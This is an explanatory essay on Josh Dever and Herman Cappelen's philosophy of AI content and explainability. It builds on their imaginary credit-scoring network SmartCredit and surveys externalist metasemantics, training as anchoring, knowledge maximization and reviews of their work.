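# Josh Dever on metasemantics, AI interpretability and explainable AI

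## The book and its example of a rejected mortgage

Josh Dever is a professor of philosophy at the University of Texas at Austin who works mainly on language and logic. His staff page, UT Austin's *Joshua Dever*, also lists metaphysics, epistemology and ancient philosophy. Dever often writes with Herman Cappelen, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and the two had written four books together before they turned to artificial intelligence. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, ask whether humans and AI systems can share concepts and communicate. They look for an answer in decades of debate in the philosophy of language about what makes a word or a thought mean what it does.

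Oxford University Press published the book on 22 April 2021. It is 184 pages long and free to read online. Cappelen and Dever write as "we", so its arguments belong to both of them. Their aims are modest, and in the abstract they present the book as a proposal for some first steps towards AI that people can interpret.

The book has a practical motivation, since institutions now use AI systems to help decide who is creditworthy, who is likely to reoffend, who has cancer and who counts as a combatant. Cappelen and Dever point out that anyone who relies on such a system presupposes that it tracks the feature they care about. They use an invented bank customer called Lucie to ask what it would take for a number on a screen to be about creditworthiness.

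### SmartCredit turns Lucie down

Lucie needs a mortgage to buy a house, so she sends her bank the information it asks for. The bank passes it to SmartCredit, an imaginary AI system that scores loan applicants from 1 to 1000. SmartCredit gives her 550, which is too low, and the bank refuses the mortgage without any human involvement.

SmartCredit is a neural network, a program built from many small units called neurons, after the cells in the brain. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight (a number that sets how much that input counts), adds the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. If a neuron receives 2, 5 and 1, and its weights are 0.5, −0.2 and 3, the total is 1 − 1 + 3 = 3. A negative weight makes an input count against the total, and a weight near zero makes the neuron almost ignore the input.

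In *Making AI Intelligible*, the SmartCredit network has ten layers of 128 neurons each. Every neuron in one layer is connected to every neuron in the next, so each pair of neighbouring layers has 128 × 128 = 16,384 connections, each with its own weight. There are nine such pairs, which makes 9 × 16,384 = 147,456 weights. Part of the answer to how SmartCredit works is therefore a list of nearly 150,000 numbers. Current language models have billions of weights or more, but even SmartCredit has far too many for anyone to read through and understand.

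The network learns those weights from old cases that human assessors have scored. Suppose an assessor gave a past applicant 720 and the untrained network gives the same applicant 310. The training procedure adjusts the weights so that the network's answer moves a little closer to 720, then goes on to the next case. After many rounds, the network's scores come close to the assessors', and the bank can use it on people no assessor has seen.

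No programmer writes a rule such as "take off forty points for a missed payment". This is normal for neural networks, because people specify how these models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on what goes on inside neural networks. The lack of written rules makes Lucie's case harder than that of a customer turned down by an old-fashioned scorecard, whose rules the bank could print.

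### What Lucie wants to know

Her first question is what "550" means. The bank can answer this one straight away. The number is a credit score, and a score of 550 means Lucie is a poor credit risk.

When the bank gives that answer, it ascribes a content to the number. Content is what an output, a sentence or a thought says or is about, and having it makes a thing capable of being true or false. *Making AI Intelligible* contrasts a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, which has content, with a sock, which isn't about anything and would be odd to call false. It is less obvious whether a machine's output has content. The New Books Network interview *Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, "Making AI Intelligible"* gives the example of a phone's voice assistant that hears a question and replies that there is a pizza shop on the corner. People report that the assistant "said" so, and Cappelen and Dever want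 to find out, among other things, whether it literally said anything.

Lucie's second question is what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness, rather than of something else or of nothing.

This is a question in metasemantics, the study of what makes something have the content it has, or, as Cappelen and Dever (2024) put it in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, "what features make things mean what they do". For example, "gift" means a present in English and poison in German. A dictionary records these ordinary facts about meaning. Metasemantics is the study of what it is about English speakers and German speakers that gives the same four letters such different meanings.

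The bank's staff decided to call the number a credit score, but that does little to settle what it means. Making the system print English words wouldn't help much either. Cappelen and Dever discuss a system that outputs the text "Lucie is high risk". They argue that although the words are ours, concluding that the output means that Lucie is high risk requires a controversial claim in metasemantics. In the system's output, our words could express something else.

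Suppose Lucie would have repaid the mortgage in full. If "550" means that she is a poor credit risk, then SmartCredit's output is wrong. But if it means something like "this applicant resembles the people whom assessors used to mark down", the output might be correct, and the mistake would be the bank's for misreading it. The screen shows 550 in either case, so deciding between the two readings requires an account of what fixes the number's meaning.

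The third question is which meaningful considerations led to the score. Lucie is asking for the kind of explanation a customer would want from a loan officer. The answer might be, for instance, that she missed several payments last year and that people who do so often default. She could check that answer, argue with it, or act on it before she applies again.

### The bank's three answers

The bank answers Lucie openly. It can describe how the network is wired and how it was trained, and it can print out every number that passed through the network when it processed her application. These answers are all true, and the last is complete in its way, but none of them satisfies her.

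Many networks could have the same layout of ten layers of 128 neurons. With different weights, those layers could sort pictures of handwritten digits. So Lucie can't tell from the layout that her number is about credit, and she can't learn anything from it about her own application.

The training history comes closer to answering Lucie's third question. It at least concerns credit, since the old cases were loan applicants and the assessors were judging how likely they were to repay. Cappelen and Dever later give training a large part in their account of how an output gets its meaning. But the history explains why SmartCredit's scores tend to resemble those of the assessors, not what in Lucie's file brought her score down to 550, and it would be the same for two applicants who had nothing in common but their score.

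The bank could also give Lucie a printout showing what entered the first layer, what each of the 1,280 neurons computed, which weights multiplied what, and how 550 came out at the end. The printout would cover all the arithmetic, and anyone with enough patience could redo it and get the same result. But if a neuron around the sixth layer passed on 0.37, for example, Lucie couldn't tell from the printout whether that had to do with her salary, her missed payments, or anything else a person could recognise as a reason for or against lending her money.

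### Looking inside and looking around

Researchers in two overlapping areas try to find better ways to read the printout. One area, explainable AI, aims to provide explanations of AI decisions that people can understand. For example, a refusal letter might add that the applicant's card debt lowered the score the most. Some methods produce such explanations by changing the inputs and observing how the output changes, with little attention to what happens in between.

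Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour by finding what its internal parts represent and do. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand. The paper also repeats the researcher Chris Olah's comparison to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, which means working back from machine code to the steps a programmer might have written. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), researchers try to identify the computations that produce an output, whereas cruder methods only show which inputs correlate with it.

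Researchers studying a photo app that recognises dogs might look for the pictures that most strongly activate one neuron, see that they all look like snouts, and conclude that the app recognises dogs partly by detecting snouts. Cappelen and Dever (2025) use a similar dog-snout example when they discuss the method in *Going Whole Hog*. Research on real image networks began in much the same way. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2014 in which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found that the early layers of one network detected edges while deeper layers responded to more complicated patterns. Most research of this kind is newer than the mortgage example, and much of it concerns language models far larger than SmartCredit.

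Whether such work could answer Lucie's second question depends on where content comes from, and philosophers disagree about that. In this debate, internalism is the view that one can find a system's content by examining its internal computation, just as one can tell whether a car runs on petrol or diesel by examining its engine. An internalist would therefore expect engineers to be able to answer Lucie's question.

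Externalism is the view that content depends partly on things outside the speaker or system, such as its history, environment and community. Whether a piece of paper is a banknote likewise depends partly on who issued it and how people treat it, so a note could match a real one fibre for fibre and still be a forgery. An externalist who wanted to know what "550" means would therefore ask about things like the cases SmartCredit trained on and what the bank does with the scores.

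Cappelen and Dever are externalists. Philosophers built the existing theories for human beings, and a neural network has no childhood and no intentions of the usual kind. So in their 2021 book, as they later describe it, Cappelen and Dever tried to remove the details specific to humans and build more abstract versions that could also apply to AI systems.

### What the authors set aside

The authors deliberately leave out several topics that readers might expect in the book, including consciousness. They ask only whether SmartCredit's output is about Lucie's credit, which is a different question from whether there is anything it is like to be SmartCredit.

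They also decline to reopen the debate over John Searle's Chinese Room, probably the most famous argument about machine minds. In this 1980 thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. People outside think the answers come from a fluent speaker, but the person inside does not understand Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. *Making AI Intelligible* has a section on whether "strong AI", the claim Searle was attacking, is possible, where they explain that they are not taking up that question.

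The authors also set aside ethics, policy and the risk that AI might destroy humanity. They draw no conclusions about what banks should do or what the law should require, including whether Lucie has a right to an explanation, even though her story sounds like a case about fair lending.

Cappelen and Dever later went beyond some of these limits. Their 2024 paper discussed existential risk, and in 2025 *Going Whole Hog* defended the much bolder claim that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans. They still declined to discuss consciousness. They said that the subject is too hard to treat in passing, that they doubt the word picks out a single thing, and that many questions about minds can be tackled without it. The 2021 argument doesn't depend on this later work and concerns a machine that only scores loan applicants.

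Cappelen and Dever hold that explaining a decision means giving the considerations that counted in its favour, and that a consideration must have content. Nobody can therefore explain SmartCredit's decision about Lucie without first settling what its output means and what gives it that meaning. They argue that the meaning comes from the system's training, use and surroundings, not from the internal computation that produced the number.

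## Why a demand for explanation assumes that outputs mean something

In 2017 the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who wanted to make research on explainable AI more rigorous, defined interpretability as the ability to explain a system, or present it in understandable terms, to a human. Cappelen and Dever object in *Making AI Intelligible* that this leaves "understandable terms" as unclear as "explanation". For example, the bank's printout of SmartCredit's arithmetic explained nothing to Lucie, even though every term in it is understandable.

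Cappelen and Dever think the missing idea is content. Their argument, from the last section of the book, goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who asks for a justification of an output assumes that the output says something, because otherwise there is nothing to justify.
2. Justifying it means giving reasons for it.
3. Reasons have content.
4. So an explainable system needs content twice, once in the output and again in the reasons.
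5. Different contents call for different reasons, so nobody can explain an output without some way to determine which content it has.

If "550" means that Lucie is likely to default, her missed payments directly support that claim. But if it means that she resembles the people whom assessors used to mark down, her missed payments support it only if those assessors cared about them.

The opening step is too strong. When a chess program moves its bishop, a spectator can sensibly ask what justifies the move, even though the move has no meaning. Someone could likewise treat the refusal of Lucie's mortgage as something the system did. The argument would then require only the reasons to have content. This makes little difference for SmartCredit, because the bank uses the output 550 as an assessment of Lucie, which can be right or wrong.

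The claim that reasons have content is harder to defend. Cappelen and Dever concede in a footnote that some philosophers take reasons to be facts, while others take them to be mental states. The fact that Lucie missed four payments is just part of the world and isn't about anything. It would count against lending to her even if nobody had recorded it. So if reasons are facts, the claim is false as stated.

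The argument might be repairable. For the missed payments to be SmartCredit's reason, and not merely a reason that exists, the network must have taken them into account somehow, and perhaps that requires it to represent them. But a critic could reply that the payments only had to affect the score, and the argument needs something more to rule that out.

If reasons are mental states, such as beliefs, they do have content. But in 2021 Cappelen and Dever thought AI systems presumably had no mental states, which would leave SmartCredit with no reasons. Their argument works best on a third view, that a reason is a consideration someone could state. They adopt that wording in *Going Whole Hog*, describing reasons as "considerations we can state in favor of our actions".

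### Alfred the sceptic

All of this is pointless if SmartCredit's outputs don't mean anything. Alfred, an invented sceptic who thinks AI researchers can manage without philosophers, believes the outputs mean nothing. Cappelen and Dever argue with him in a dialogue near the start of *Making AI Intelligible*, where he repeatedly gives up one position for another.

Dever begins with the idea that we are speaking loosely when we talk of AI "saying" things, as drivers are when they complain that the car doesn't want to start. A driver can easily explain that the complaint means the engine won't turn over. It is much less clear what "SmartCredit says Lucie is a poor risk" would be short for. The bank, at least, seems to take it literally, since it turns down a mortgage because of it.

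The suggestion that the user is speaking through SmartCredit, as a writer does with a pen, doesn't fit very well. People who write with a pen usually know what they want to say, but a loan officer has nothing to say about Lucie's credit until the score appears, and Lucie's own case doesn't involve a loan officer.

Alfred then suggests that the programmer gives the output its meaning, since the programmer decided what would appear on the screen. Cappelen and Dever reply with the case of a perverse programmer who takes a network that detects cancerous moles and relabels its output, so that it displays a message that someone is guilty of murder where it used to report cancer. The network still responds to moles exactly as before, and it would be absurd to think it now delivers murder verdicts. So a programmer can't make an output mean something just by choosing the label. That seems right, although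 the case leaves open whether a programmer's intentions help to fix the meaning when the system is suited to the job.

Alfred's last position is that outputs only prompt people to take the right action. On his view, if the bank loses less money by refusing everyone below some score, it doesn't matter what the score means. But this doesn't explain what makes the action right. Refusing Lucie is sensible if she is a poor risk, and that is the bank's reason for wanting to refuse her. If the score is only a prompt that has worked so far, it gives the bank nothing to tell her when she asks why she was refused.

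A stubborn Alfred could accept that. He never promised Lucie an explanation, and he could say that banks should use these systems if they work and stop pretending that anyone can justify their outputs. The argument from explainability doesn't work against someone who is willing to do without explanations.

Cappelen and Dever say at several points that they don't claim to have refuted the sceptic. According to a review in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, the essential premise of *Making AI Intelligible* is that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human utterances. Cappelen and Dever mostly want to know how the outputs could have those contents, and the book offers no proof that they do for readers who reject the appearance from the start.

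### Evidence without content

Towards the end of the book, Cappelen and Dever consider a better position than any of Alfred's, which is that outputs are evidence but have no content. The rings of a tree are excellent evidence of its age, but they are not a statement about it. Similarly, a doctor can learn from a column of mercury that a child has a fever without taking its height to be a claim.

The idea works rather well for SmartCredit. Suppose the bank finds that 180 of 1,000 past borrowers who scored about 550 defaulted, compared with 40 of 1,000 who scored about 750. The bank doesn't need to know what "550" means to conclude that someone like Lucie has roughly an 18 per cent chance of defaulting, four and a half times the figure for the higher group.

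The view also handles the case of the perverse programmer, because the output is evidence about moles even if the screen displays a claim about murder. And it saves Alfred's suggestion that the user does the talking. The loan officer doesn't need to know in advance what to say, because she can read the score, infer that Lucie is a poor risk and then say so herself, as the doctor does with the thermometer.

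Someone who treats SmartCredit's scores as signs, in the way that spots are a sign of measles, can't strictly call a score false. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out in 1957 that when spots mean measles in this sense, nobody means anything by them. If the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots didn't mean measles after all, so they weren't false. A user of the scores could still call one misleading, or say that the system has broken down, and many people who use instruments could accept this restriction.

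Cappelen and Dever reply with the example of a network that detects stop signs. Such networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, even though their record may be excellent. These perturbations are small, deliberate changes to an image that a person might not notice but that make the network classify the image as something else. The network then fails to produce the stop-sign output for a sign that any driver would recognise. Cappelen and Dever use such failures to argue that one can't take the reliability of outputs for granted while ignoring their content.

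The example shows that reliability is hard to establish, but not that it requires content. A thermometer in direct sunlight gives a bad reading of the air temperature, and people can deal with this by learning how thermometers work and keeping them in the shade, without a theory of what the mercury means. Similarly, engineers might find that the network responds to some pattern of colour and texture that stop signs normally have. They would then expect it to fail when someone disturbs the pattern but leaves the sign recognisable. They could thus explain when the output is good evidence by describing only what it varies with.

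In a footnote to *Going Whole Hog* about how people recognise minds, Cappelen and Dever point out that one can reliably detect a feature by detecting another that usually accompanies it, but that this method can't be expected to work when the two don't occur together. Adversarial perturbations seem to be cases of this kind for networks that recognise signs.

Part of their reply still holds. An output can be reliable only as a sign of something, and the stop-sign output correlates with many things besides stop signs. But a defender of the evidence view can say that the people using the system choose what to check it against. For example, the car's engineers test the output against stop signs because those are what they care about.

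The evidence view is weaker when Lucie asks which considerations led to her score. The bank can tell her that 18 per cent of people with similar scores default. This is a good reason for the bank to refuse her, but its content belongs to the bank's statement, and the reason would be the same for every applicant who scored 550. So the view can explain why the bank relies on SmartCredit, but it leaves out the idea that SmartCredit had reasons of its own.

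### Loose talk about chatbots

In *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length manuscript from 2025, Cappelen and Dever return to the charge of loose talk. They now discuss chatbots, which are much better material because people talk to them and quote them every day.

They start from the fact that people who speak loosely usually back down when challenged. Someone who says the fridge is angry will admit, if asked, that the ice machine keeps switching off. But someone who says ChatGPT explained how to get from Heathrow to central London is likely to say yes if asked "Does ChatGPT tell you things?", and to describe the directions.

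Loose talk also goes with words such as "roughly", as in "dinner will be ready in roughly an hour". But "Claude roughly answered my question" can only mean that the answer was a bit off the point, not that Claude did something resembling answering. People also say things like "Simon answered our question, and so did Claude". If "answered" were loose for Claude, it would have to be loose for Simon too, and there is no reason why it should be. Finally, loose talk normally has a strict version, as when a speaker replaces "an hour" with "fifty-five minutes". Nobody seems to have a strict version of "Claude answered" to use when being careful.

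These tests improve on the exchange with Alfred. But Cappelen and Dever invented the dialogues, which only support the claim that people mean what they say about chatbots, and people can be sincere but wrong. They answer that humans are extremely good at telling which things have minds, and if pressed they would put the success rate at well over 99 per cent. That record comes almost entirely from people, animals and objects like fridges, so it is hard to know how far to trust it for something as new as a chatbot.

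It is also doubtful how much of this applies to SmartCredit. A loan officer who was asked "Did it really say she was a bad risk?" might well back off and say only "It gave her 550".

Cappelen and Dever also consider the suggestion, which they credit chiefly to Mallory (2023), that people are pretending when they treat a chatbot as speaking. When children at a pretend tea party use leaves as cups and the wind takes a leaf, someone in the game has lost a cup. Text on a screen could similarly be a prop in a game where the chatbot has spoken. Cappelen and Dever object that such games end, and that players can change the rules, for instance by deciding that a broken stick is still a whole sword. Chatbot users don't decide that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" will now count as a question about Hitchcock films.

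The thought behind Alfred's appeals to the user and the programmer also underlies the objection that a chatbot's words only borrow their meaning from people. The reply is that human thoughts borrow much of their meaning too. Alex, for example, can believe that quarks come in three colours only because she has learned words that already had those meanings. If borrowed meaning doesn't prevent Alex from having a belief, it shouldn't by itself prevent a chatbot from having one.

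### From meaning to minds

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever tried to show how outputs could have content even if the systems producing them had no beliefs, as they thought was arguably the case. In *Going Whole Hog*, they start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They argue that something that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and that whatever knows something also believes it. They also argue that answering is an action, that actions come with intentions, and that intentions come with goals. They conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and plans.

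They present these links as evidence, not as definitions. If Jones is standing over a body with a knife, it is reasonable to think Jones is the murderer, even though Jones could be innocent. Similarly, they say, the mere possibility of a system that answers questions without a mind does little to weaken the case that ChatGPT has one. A stronger objection would have to identify a specific feature that minds need and ChatGPT lacks, and they spend much of the manuscript going through candidates.

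*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes the manuscript as an exception in a debate where most people defend or attack one mental capacity at a time. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the wider, ongoing dispute to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which suggests that better chatbots alone won't end it.

The manuscript isn't entirely consistent on this point either. Its thesis implies that ChatGPT has both beliefs and desires, but in a late chapter adapted from their 2024 paper, Cappelen and Dever suggest that familiar AI systems perhaps have nothing like desires and only something analogous to beliefs.

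The change that matters most for explanation is in method, because Cappelen and Dever now think it is usually a mistake to start with a theory of understanding and then check whether a machine fits it. Mandarin speakers can find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by talking to her, without first settling what a language is. If they are right, people can often tell what a chatbot's answer means by understanding it, without any metasemantics. The 2021 argument demands a way to determine content, and ordinary conversation may be enough.

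They still maintain their earlier warning that a system's words alone don't guarantee its meaning. They add in a footnote that what a system means may sometimes stop being obvious, and that in those cases "we might want to fall back on controversial metasemantics". SmartCredit's 550 is surely one of those cases, since it is a bare number from a system that nobody can talk to.

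## How training and use would give an output its meaning

Sometimes it is easy to find out what a bare number means by reading the program that printed it. *Making AI Intelligible* gives the example of a program that tests whether a number is prime. Given 91, such a program might try dividing by 2, 3 and so on until it reaches 7, which divides 91 exactly, and then print 0. Given 97, it would find no divisor and print 1. A programmer new to the program could tell from the code that 1 means "prime".

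Nobody could do the same with the bank's printout of SmartCredit's arithmetic. But this contrast with the prime-number program doesn't yet show that the content lies outside the arithmetic. If someone scrambled the prime-number program until no human could follow it, its output would presumably mean what it did before. An internalist can say that SmartCredit's weights are as hard to read as the scrambled program, but that the content is still in them and better tools could find it.

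The case for externalism therefore rests more on two comparisons, one of which is with money. Examining a banknote under a microscope wouldn't reveal its value or whether it is real or a perfect forgery. This shows that a thing can have an important property that no inspection of it would reveal, but not that content is such a property.

Two people can be alike inside and still have different beliefs because they live in different surroundings. In the best-known example, from the 1970s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical. A woman on Earth who knows no chemistry thinks that water is wet, and her double on the other planet has a thought she would put in the same words. The woman's thought is about H2O and her double's is about the other chemical, although neither could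 find any difference by introspection.

Suppose two networks end up with exactly the same weights by chance, one trained on loan applications and the other on records of dairy cows, with milk yields in the column where the bank had put salaries. Both print 550 for the same row of numbers, but it is hard to believe that the dairy network has assessed anyone's loan application. Someone who examined only the weights could not tell which network was which.

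Outside facts affect content but don't fully determine it. If SmartCredit's weights were random, no amount of contact with loan applications would make 550 an assessment. In chapter 4, Cappelen and Dever allow that internal states do "some of the work" of fixing content, but in their last chapter they write that content "cannot be found" by looking there. The two passages are consistent if the later one means that nobody can find content by looking *only* there, and the arguments support nothing stronger. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, cites the book with approval but adds that externalism only gives external features some role in fixing meaning, so externalists can't ignore internal ones.

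### From baptisms to training data

Philosophers have been working on theories of how outside facts fix content for about fifty years, but these theories rely on what people do and intend. In lectures in 1970, Saul Kripke proposed that a name begins with something like a baptism. Parents look at a baby and call her Ada. Their friends pick up the name from them, others pick it up from the friends, and each person intends to use it for whoever the previous speaker was talking about. Someone at the far end of this chain can refer to Ada while knowing hardly anything about her. Kripke extended the idea to words for kinds, such as "gold", which people can introduce with samples.

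SmartCredit can't look at a baby or intend to name one, so Cappelen and Dever apply their method of removing whatever is specific to humans from a theory. This reduces the baptism to anchoring, the event or process that first ties an expression to what it is about, and the chain to some way of passing that tie on.

Training anchors the term "high risk". This is easier to see if the assessors label past applicants as high risk or not, and SmartCredit outputs the probability that an applicant is high risk instead of a score out of 1000. A scoring function, which is a rule for measuring mistakes, compares each probability with the label and sets a penalty, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that penalty.

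The labelled applicants correspond to the gold samples. The scoring function partly fills the role of a human namer's intention, because it sets those samples as the standard for the network's outputs. If the bank later copies the network to a new branch or gives it a small update, the content carries over, roughly as a name keeps its reference when it passes from one speaker to another.

Reference can change along a chain like this. Gareth Evans, another philosopher of language, pointed out that "Madagascar" apparently once named part of the African mainland, until Marco Polo misunderstood it and used it for the island, without anyone deciding to change its meaning. If the bank updates a network every month with new cases, the meaning of the network's outputs could drift in the same way. Cappelen and Dever discuss examples of drifting reference in chapter 5.

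Biased labelling at the start of the chain is also a problem. A few lumps of fool's gold among the samples don't stop "gold" from meaning gold, so a few mislabelled applicants needn't matter either. But suppose the assessors consistently marked down people from one district. Most of the applicants they labelled "high risk" would be poor risks, but all of them would be people the assessors disliked, and it is unclear which of these features training anchored. In *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, a review of the book, Mścisławski (2022) notes that the correctness of a trained system's answers depends on what the humans training it take to be true. Samples of gold share an atomic structure that chemists could discover later, which helps settle what "gold" means, but poor credit risks share no hidden structure, and banks partly decide where "high risk" begins.

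Anchoring explains only the meaning of the words "high risk", but SmartCredit's output also has to be about Lucie. The output refers to her because she is the dominant causal source of the information that produced it, an idea that comes from Evans. It predicates high risk of her, or applies that description to her, because its function is to lead to judgements that guide action.

In the book, Cappelen is sceptical that assertion is a useful category at all, while Dever is sympathetic to Peter Hanks's view that predicating something of a person already involves taking a stand on whether it is true. On that view, a system that could predicate high risk of Lucie would already have committed itself, without a separate act of assertion.

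### How the penalty for mistakes could change the meaning

*Making AI Intelligible* compares two common scoring functions. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probability and the truth for each class. Log-loss is the negative logarithm, here to base 10, of the probability the network gave to the true answer.

Suppose an applicant really is high risk and the network gives that a probability of only 0.01. The Brier penalty is (1 − 0.01)² + (0 − 0.99)² = 1.9602, and the log-loss penalty is 2. If the network becomes even more confident in its mistake and lowers the probability to 0.001, the Brier penalty rises to 1.996002, which is hardly a change. The log-loss penalty rises to 3. (The formula printed in the book doesn't add up both classes, although its figures do. Counting one class would halve the Brier penalties and leave the comparison as it is.)

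Cappelen and Dever use bitcoin speculators to show how this choice could affect content. For example, the training cases might include 100 speculators, 60 of them high risk. One network could recognise 40 of those 60 and give them a probability of 0.999, but give 0.001 to the other 20 and to the 40 safe speculators. A cruder network could give all 100 speculators 0.9. Both networks handle everyone else equally well.

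| Network | Total Brier penalty | Total log-loss penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 20 high-risk speculators | 39.9 | 60.0 |
| Flags every speculator | 66.0 | 42.7 |

Training with the Brier score favours the network that tracks high risk and makes some mistakes, while log-loss favours the network that flags every speculator, because it penalises the first network's 20 very confident mistakes more than the second's 40 milder ones. The bank gave both networks the same labelled cases and changed only how mistakes were scored. That may be a reason not to describe the cruder network as detecting something else, namely whether an applicant is "a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk non-speculator".

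The effect depends on the networks being fairly limited. Both scores are lowest on average when a network's output matches the true frequency. A more flexible network that couldn't separate the 20 risky speculators it missed from the 40 safe ones would therefore learn to give all 60 a probability of one in three, whichever score the bank used. So the choice of scoring function matters most when a network can't learn to give intermediate probabilities like this, and not every such choice changes what an output means.

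### Whose knowledge counts

There are two theories of what the output of the bank's cruder network means. If the labels determine the output's meaning, it means "high risk", and the network is wrong about 40 speculators. If whatever the network responds to determines the meaning, the output means the longer phrase, and the network is right about all 100. We can't tell from the labels or the weights which theory to believe.

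Cappelen and Dever propose knowledge maximization, which means choosing the theory that gives the interpreter the most knowledge. They adapt the idea from Timothy Williamson, who wanted interpreters to maximize the knowledge they attribute to the speaker. SmartCredit might not know anything, so Cappelen and Dever count the knowledge of the humans who read its output.

The rule seems to favour "high risk". A bank that reads the output this way can learn who is likely to default, which is what it wants to know. If the output has the longer meaning, the bank learns nothing about speculators except that they speculate, which it could have learned from the application form.

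But this depends on how many speculators there are. If 100 of 10,000 applicants are speculators, the mistakes about them do little harm. If half are, a large share of the flags are right only 60 per cent of the time, and a bank that believes them doesn't know much. The longer meaning then looks better, since at least it is true. Comparing the two meanings also requires a way to weigh a few useful pieces of knowledge against many dull ones. According to Mścisławski, the book raises the question of whether to maximise general or specific knowledge.

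The harder problem is that people want to know different things. Suppose Lucie owns some bitcoin. The bank wants to know whether she will default, so the rule points towards the meaning "high risk". Lucie wants to know why she was flagged, and she learns more from the longer meaning, because it shows that owning bitcoin was enough to flag her. She could object to that, or sell her bitcoin and apply again.

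If each interpreter's interests fix the content, then the output means one thing for the bank and another for Lucie. When the bank says the output was right and Lucie says it was wrong, they might not be disagreeing. If instead only the bank's interests count, then whoever owns a system helps determine what its outputs mean, which is awkward for a theory meant to help explain decisions to the people they affect. Cappelen and Dever say that the knowledge that matters is human, not the machine's, but this doesn't settle whether it is the bank staff's or Lucie's.

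A defender could apply the rule once, to theories of content in general, rather than separately to each dispute. Whichever theory gave people the most knowledge across many systems would then determine what 550 means for everyone, so the meaning wouldn't split. But this would require adding up knowledge across people with opposed interests, and it isn't obvious how to do that.

### When the bank changes the goal

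So far the bank has trained SmartCredit on risk and used it to measure risk. In the last chapter of *Making AI Intelligible*, the bank's software is instead trained to improve the bank's overall financial health.

A riskier borrower can be much more profitable than a safer one. Suppose one applicant has a 20 per cent chance of defaulting, and would bring in £60,000 if she repaid and cost the bank £80,000 if she didn't. Her expected profit is 0.8 × £60,000 − 0.2 × £80,000 = £32,000. Another applicant has only a 2 per cent chance of defaulting, but would bring in just £10,000 because he would repay early. With the same loss on default, his expected profit is £8,200. Software that had learned to predict profit would score her far above him, and a loan officer who still read the scores as creditworthiness would think she was the safer borrower.

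The simplest response is to base the output's content on the new goal, so that a low score now means "lending to this person would be bad for the bank". That works for these two applicants but not in general, because the goal is too broad to distinguish the meanings of different systems' outputs. If the bank also trained its fraud detector and its customer chatbot on overall financial health, a fraud alarm and an answer about opening hours would both be statements about the bank's finances.

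Timing is also a problem. When retraining begins, the goal is completely new but the weights have barely changed. If the goal determined content, every score would immediately change its meaning, while the software went on treating applicants almost exactly as before. The software might also never get very good at predicting profit, and might instead track something that usually goes with profit, such as the size of the loan.

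Millière and Buckner describe a similar mistake about language models, which they call the redescription fallacy. People see that a model was trained to predict the next word and infer that it does nothing else. This treats the training objective as a complete description of what the model does.

The case is also difficult for the anchoring account. SmartCredit was originally trained to match "high risk" labels, so the training easily gave its scores the right content. After the goal changes, the original anchoring still supports reading the scores as being about risk, the new training supports reading them as being about profit, and the staff may not have noticed any difference. Under knowledge maximization, the bank should probably start reading the scores as being about profit, but the principle doesn't determine when during the retraining the old reading stopped being correct.

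### Reviews and rival accounts

Mścisławski admires the book's clarity but complains that it never explains what Cappelen and Dever mean by "content" and gives no ontological background, that is, no account of what kind of thing content is. The gap matters here, even though one can often study what gives a thing some property without first defining the property, as economists do with money. Suppose that every bitcoin speculator happened to be high risk. "High risk" and the longer phrase about speculators would then apply to exactly the same people. If content depends only on whom an output applies to, the two phrases have the same content, but they would give Lucie very different explanations.

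Mścisławski also finds that the book moves from one theory to the next without sufficient justification, and doesn't make clear whether a theory that runs into trouble has failed for good. This is partly unfair, because referring to Lucie, meaning "high risk" and applying one to the other are different tasks that may need different theories. But nobody could use the book's theories to compute what 550 means after the change of goal. Mścisławski says the book ends with only an outline of how to continue. Nikhil Mahant, reviewing *Making AI Intelligible* in *Philosophical Quarterly*, similarly describes its contribution as high-level observations about how an account of AI content should proceed.

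The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière give a more specific account in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They hold that an internal state of a system represents something in the world if it meets two conditions. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of human writers, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed. Their main example is a chatbot that developers train further for factual accuracy. This training preserves states that help the chatbot give true answers, and it does so because of how those states relate to the world.

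This deals with one of the bank's problems. Biologists would explain a frog's fly-tracking brain activity by how it helped ancestral frogs survive and breed, but on accounts of this kind the activity represents flies, not breeding. Similarly, part of the retrained software could represent the risk of default, even though training kept that part only because it helped the bank's profits. Coelho Mollo and Millière developed their account from theories of biological minds, and they think neural networks may need a substantially different one, perhaps with contents unlike any human concept.

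Grindrod thinks theories of mental content are the wrong starting point for language models. A speaker can use a word meaningfully by relying on a language that other people already maintain, and Grindrod argues that a language model can do this too, even if it has no meaningful mental states. On the version of this view that draws on Evans, a model can use a name but can't help maintain the naming practice. The proposal suits a chatbot much better than SmartCredit, because SmartCredit's output of 550 isn't a word in anyone's language.

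A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, rejects the appeal to training history and proposes that content depends on "deployment functions", which are whatever people design, deploy or use a system to do. A part of the system gets its function from what it contributes to that use, even if no engineer knows about the contribution. The abstract compares this with Roman concrete, which lasts well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny crack-resistant plates. The Romans didn't know this, but forming the plates was still the minerals' function, because it helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

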